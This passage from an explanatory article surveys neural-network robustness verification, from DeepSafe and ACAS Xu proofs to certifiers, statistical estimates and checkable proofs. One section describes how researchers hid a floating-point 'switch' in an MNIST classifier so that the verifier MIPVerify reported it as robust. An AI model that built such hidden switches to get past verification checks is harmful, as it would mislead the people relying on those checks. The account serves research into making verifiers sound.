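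In *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's practical safety-assurance guidance, Grese and Păsăreanu recommend DeepSafe for larger regions than ordinary local robustness checks cover. They too suggest using safe regions as guards. They also describe a change to the method, in which the verifier searches for the largest radius it can prove safe around each centre instead of testing one fixed radius. A cluster that fails at the original radius can still yield a smaller safe region. Because Păsăreanu helped create DeepSafe, the guidance is not an independent endorsement.

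### Covering many inputs at once

Irfan, Julian and colleagues later addressed several of DeepSafe's weaknesses in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, which studied networks for a related system, ACAS sXu. They grouped neighbouring entries of the original lookup table that had the same advisory and enclosed them in boxes, so the labels came from the table and not from the network under test. When a box contained a counterexample, they divided it into smaller boxes and measured what share of its volume they could prove robust. They applied this to a random sample of about 1% of the boxes for 45 networks.

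These networks were not robust everywhere. However, Irfan and colleagues also modelled the aircraft's motion and proved that, under the model's assumptions, an aircraft following the advisories would avoid a collision. A wrong advisory near a boundary may do no harm if the next one corrects it, so a network that is not robust everywhere may still be safe.

Another approach uses the network's own structure to find regions. In *SafeDNN*, a talk about a NASA project, Păsăreanu described a method that records which ReLUs are active for a given input. All inputs that produce the same pattern in the relevant layers form a region with flat sides, and a verifier can check whether they share a label. For ACAS Xu, the method produced readable rules giving ranges of distance, direction and speed for which the advisory is always "clear of conflict".

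Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen kept the usual balls around individual test inputs but verified several together. Their tool, BaVerLy, groups inputs that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, where similar inputs tend to be closer together, and then analyses them jointly. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy identifies a ball that may have caused the failure, checks it alone, and continues with the others. It remains sound and complete, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. It improves only speed and still leaves the inputs between the balls unchecked.

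A certifier can also do most of its computation before any inputs are chosen. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that computes, once per network, a limit on how fast the gap between each pair of scores can change. If the winning label leads every other label by more than the limit for that pair times the permitted distance, no change within that distance can alter the answer. Certifying each new input then takes little computation, but loose limits can leave a robust input without a certificate.

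Proofs of global robustness would remove the need to choose points or clusters, but the definition must still let the label change at a legitimate boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by considering only confident answers, with confidence calculated by converting the network's scores to probabilities. Under the stricter version of its definition, a small change must never alter a confident answer, while the weaker version lets two nearby inputs get different labels unless the network is confident about both.

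Their tool, TwoSafe, follows two runs of the network at once and bounds the difference between them. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region into slightly overlapping parts. Without the overlap, it could miss a pair of nearby inputs on opposite sides of a split.

Athavale and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, allowing each input quantity to change by 0.001. TwoSafe proved the stricter property in about three minutes for answers with confidence above 0.99, and in just under two hours for those above 0.7. At 0.6 it reached the two-hour limit, though it proved the weaker property in about 115 minutes. The previous tool for this kind of robustness had handled only 15 ReLUs. But the proofs cover only one box of the input space, where the intruder is distant and much slower, and the permitted change is a tenth of the smallest distance in Katz and colleagues'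 first single-point tests.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of global robustness close to the one Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its tool, SABRE, bounds the difference between two runs of the network at every unit. If the result is inconclusive, SABRE splits the problem according to whether the difference at one unit is positive or negative. On 817 problems, including some from ACAS Xu, it solved more than did methods that split on individual ReLUs. Its proofs are sound, but it cannot settle every query because it still approximates the differences after splitting.

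## Using proofs to grade an attack and a defence

While DeepSafe looked for regions where a network is safe, another of Katz's projects used Reluplex to measure how well an attack and a defence worked. It tested the argument, which Katz also made in his 2018 lectures, that a failed attack can't replace a proof. He thought proofs were worth the extra computation, especially for safety-critical systems.

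*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017, revised 2018) gave evidence for Katz's warning that new attacks break defences built against older ones. It reported that new attacks had already broken seven, more than half, of the defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

A defence that withstands every known attack may have made the network more robust, or it may only have made adversarial examples harder for those attacks to find. The minimal distortion, which is the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example, can distinguish these cases because it does not depend on any attack.

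### Searching for the nearest adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues used binary search to find the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. They chose a wrong label as the target and ran an attack to get a first adversarial example. Its distance from the image was the initial upper limit, and the lower limit was zero. They then asked Reluplex whether any input within the distance halfway between the limits received the target label. If Reluplex found one (SAT), they lowered the upper limit to that example's distance. If it proved that none existed (UNSAT), they raised the lower limit to the distance tested. The search stopped when the limits were less than 0.001 apart. From a starting distance of 0.042, six halvings are enough.

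The team trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and an accuracy of 97%. They arbitrarily selected ten test images and tried all nine wrong digits as targets for each, giving 90 searches, and ran these on two versions of the network with two distances, L∞ and L1. The L1 searches were slower, partly because the L1 distance needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which is over ten times as many as the network contains.

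The attack under test was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini had developed with David Wagner. It looks for an input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

where d is the distance from the original image, g measures how far the target label's score is below the highest other score, and c sets the balance between them. When the target label wins, g is zero. The attack uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that reduces this sum fastest.

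The defence was adversarial training, in the form proposed by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. During training, an attack alters each image, within a set distance of the original, to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns from the altered images. Only one of the two versions of the network was trained this way.

### How close the attack came

The table covers only the searches that finished. The last column averages the improvement in each case, so it can differ from the improvement calculated from the averages.

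| Network and distance | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, Reluplex | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On average, the attack came within about 12% of the optimum under L∞. Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from the six L1 searches on the ordinary network.

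Some misses were much larger than the average. In many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack had found. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the example Reluplex had found, the attack reached that example too. Random first steps made little difference, so an attacker without Reluplex's result could not easily have found the closer example.

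### Whether the defence worked

To evaluate adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex had solved for both networks. The mean minimal distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper also calls this a 423% improvement, but a factor of 4.23 is a 323% increase.

The distances found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.180, a factor of 4.3, so testing alone would have given the defence almost the same grade. Only the proofs could show that this grade was right. If the defence had just made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find, the gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum would have widened after training. The gap was about 12% before training and 11% after.

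The study therefore supports both sides of the argument. It took proofs, not more attacks, to establish that a good attack had been nearly right on a small network. Such an attack may be enough for engineers who need an estimate of average robustness, but those who need a guarantee for a particular input cannot rely on it because it sometimes missed by a wide margin.

The factor of 4.2 also needs qualification. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training had brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%. The 35 cases exclude every search that timed out on the ordinary network, so they are not a random sample. Across all 90 cases, using the closest example found before any timeout, the mean distance rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. That figure is not proven, because closer examples may exist in the cases where the search timed out.

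Carlini and colleagues could not explain why Reluplex finished so many more searches on the adversarially trained network. They suspected that this network relied less on switching its ReLUs between active and inactive. They counted the ReLUs that switched between each image and its adversarial example, and found no statistically significant difference between the two networks.

They hoped that small tests like this would also reveal something about large networks. They reasoned that a defence that fails on a large data set would probably fail on a small one too, where a verifier could expose the failure. Success on a small network would then increase confidence in a defence, but this argument is inductive, and the proofs do not carry over to large networks.

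### Can the verifier be trusted?

The study's lower limits depend on UNSAT answers, which a mistake in the verifier could make wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

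Later research showed that the danger is real. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness results for a pretrained network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network to make the verifier MIPVerify give wrong results.

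Zombori and colleagues exploited the fact that the order of addition can change a computer's result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 equals 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ equals 0, because adding 1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged. They built a unit that works as a switch when the network adds the 1 last, but appears to be always off when a solver uses a different order. They hid the switch in an MNIST classifier, where making the top-left pixel slightly brighter changed every prediction to the next digit. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images had an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1, the same as for the original network, although the correct figure was 100%.

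Zombori and colleagues also proposed a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to a billionth of its value. This leaves normal accuracy intact but disturbs the exact cancellation. The switch stops working in about half of the altered networks, and the verifier can usually detect it in the rest. They expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

Verifiers can also fail on networks that nobody designed to fool them in this way. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 queries whose correct answer was always UNSAT. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, wrongly answered SAT five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors, though they left some queries unsolved. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the permitted distance was 99.9%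 of the exact limit.

A false UNSAT is more dangerous than a false SAT, which only makes a robust network look unsafe, and running the supposed counterexample through the network can expose the error. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found a verifier that could return a false UNSAT. When a query listed several possible violations, such as several wrong labels, one of the verifier's routines returned only the result for the last one, so the answer was UNSAT if an earlier label could win but the last could not. The developers have since fixed the bug.

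In 2026, VNN-COMP changed how it treats borderline counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers count as correct, because relaxing the constraints can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that returned UNSAT.

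This rule makes SAT answers more reliable but does little to check UNSAT ones. The competition has no independent record of the right answers, so a false UNSAT goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

Katz's group addressed this problem in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) by making the Marabou verifier produce evidence for UNSAT results. The evidence is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a short calculation showing that the case is impossible, and a separate program can check these calculations without repeating the search.

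Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. As before, b and f are a ReLU's input and output. The equations are b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁ and y = f₂, and the query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three cases:

- **First ReLU inactive:** b₁ must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- **First active, second inactive:** f₂ must be 0, but y must be at least 0.25.
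- **Both active:** combining the equations gives b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2, but an active ReLU needs b₂ to be at least 0.

For the last case, the certificate is a list of multipliers that the checker uses to combine the equations. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the constraints have no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare the result with the bounds.

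Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, 113 of which Marabou answered with UNSAT. The checker fully accepted the proofs for 97 of those 113 queries, and rejected only 77 of the more than 1.46 million final cases in the proofs. The team passed the 77 rejected cases to cvc5, a solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each as UNSAT in under 20 seconds despite the faulty certificates. Producing proofs added only 5.7% to the running time on average. However, the researchers had to turn off some of Marabou's techniques, and the proofs did not cover its preprocessing.

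The checker can contain errors too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove that the checker is correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, so that users don't need to trust the solver.

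Proof size is another difficulty, because a proof has to record every case split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that a complete proof may need a lot of memory even for a small network. The same UNSAT result can have several proofs, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) covers how to make proofs smaller. Some verification tools also don't include proof checking yet. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) lists it as future work for Vehicle, which connects verifiers to theorem provers.

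Checkable proofs work well against errors in the verifier, but they don't resolve one of the problems Zombori and colleagues raised. A proof normally covers a network that calculates with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds them and may add them in a different order on different hardware. A complete guarantee would also have to cover those details.

### Networks too large for a proof

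Exact methods cannot handle today's large language models, and Katz has also worked on a statistical alternative. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates the probability that a random change within a given distance will produce a confident mistake. Such changes can come from a scratched camera lens or a communication fault. Levy and Katz modelled the method on aviation safety, where regulators accept that parts sometimes fail but limit how often.

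RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of an input and records, for each, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. It then fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to these values and calculates how often they would exceed a chosen threshold. In one example with 10,000 altered images, the average was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a robustness score of about 96%. The values followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, RoMA transforms the values and reports failure if they still do not fit. A related tool, gRoMA (2023), measures global robustness.

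Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, applied RoMA to language models that classify text, for instance as positive or negative in sentiment. They replaced words with others of similar meaning, producing up to 1,000 versions of each sentence. They checked RoMA's accuracy against an exact algorithm on small networks and found errors of at most 1%. RoMA took less than 16 minutes on ACAS Xu problems that the exact algorithm could not finish in 24 hours.

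RoMA needs no access to a model's weights, but it provides no worst-case guarantee. A network can score 99.98% and still have an adversarial example near every input, and an attacker needs only one. The estimate also depends on the fitted curve being accurate for rare events that the sample may not contain. Levy and Katz check the fit with a statistical test, but passing it does not prove that the curve is right, just as surviving an attack does not prove robustness. A poor fit matters most when failures must be very rare. Levy and Katz cite an aviation limit of one extremely improbable failure per billion operating hours, and an error of 1% is far too large to show that a network meets it.

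### Threats outside the distance ball

A proof of local robustness covers only changes within the chosen distance, and real changes may fall outside it. A sticker on a stop sign alters a few pixels a great deal, so the new image is far from the original in L∞ distance. Moving the camera slightly can also cause large pixel changes along sharp edges, although a driver would still see the same sign.

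Carlini and colleagues called the choice of distance a difficult question and used L1 and L∞ for consistency with earlier research, including every defence at ICLR 2018. Levy and colleagues found that the robustness of language models differed considerably between types of change, which suggests that the choice matters. A network that withstands one type may be vulnerable to another.

One reply is that robustness at small distances is a minimum requirement. If a change too faint to see can alter the label, the network has a fault whatever other threats it faces. A better reply is that verifiers can work with any region their input language can describe, not only balls, and the format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 also allows nonlinear operations. The ten ACAS Xu safety properties already used physically meaningful ranges of distance, angle and speed.

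This reply is convincing for aircraft sensors but weaker for photographs. To prove that a car recognises stop signs, someone would have to define mathematically every image that a driver would read as a stop sign. A tester can put a sticker on a real sign and photograph it without needing that definition.
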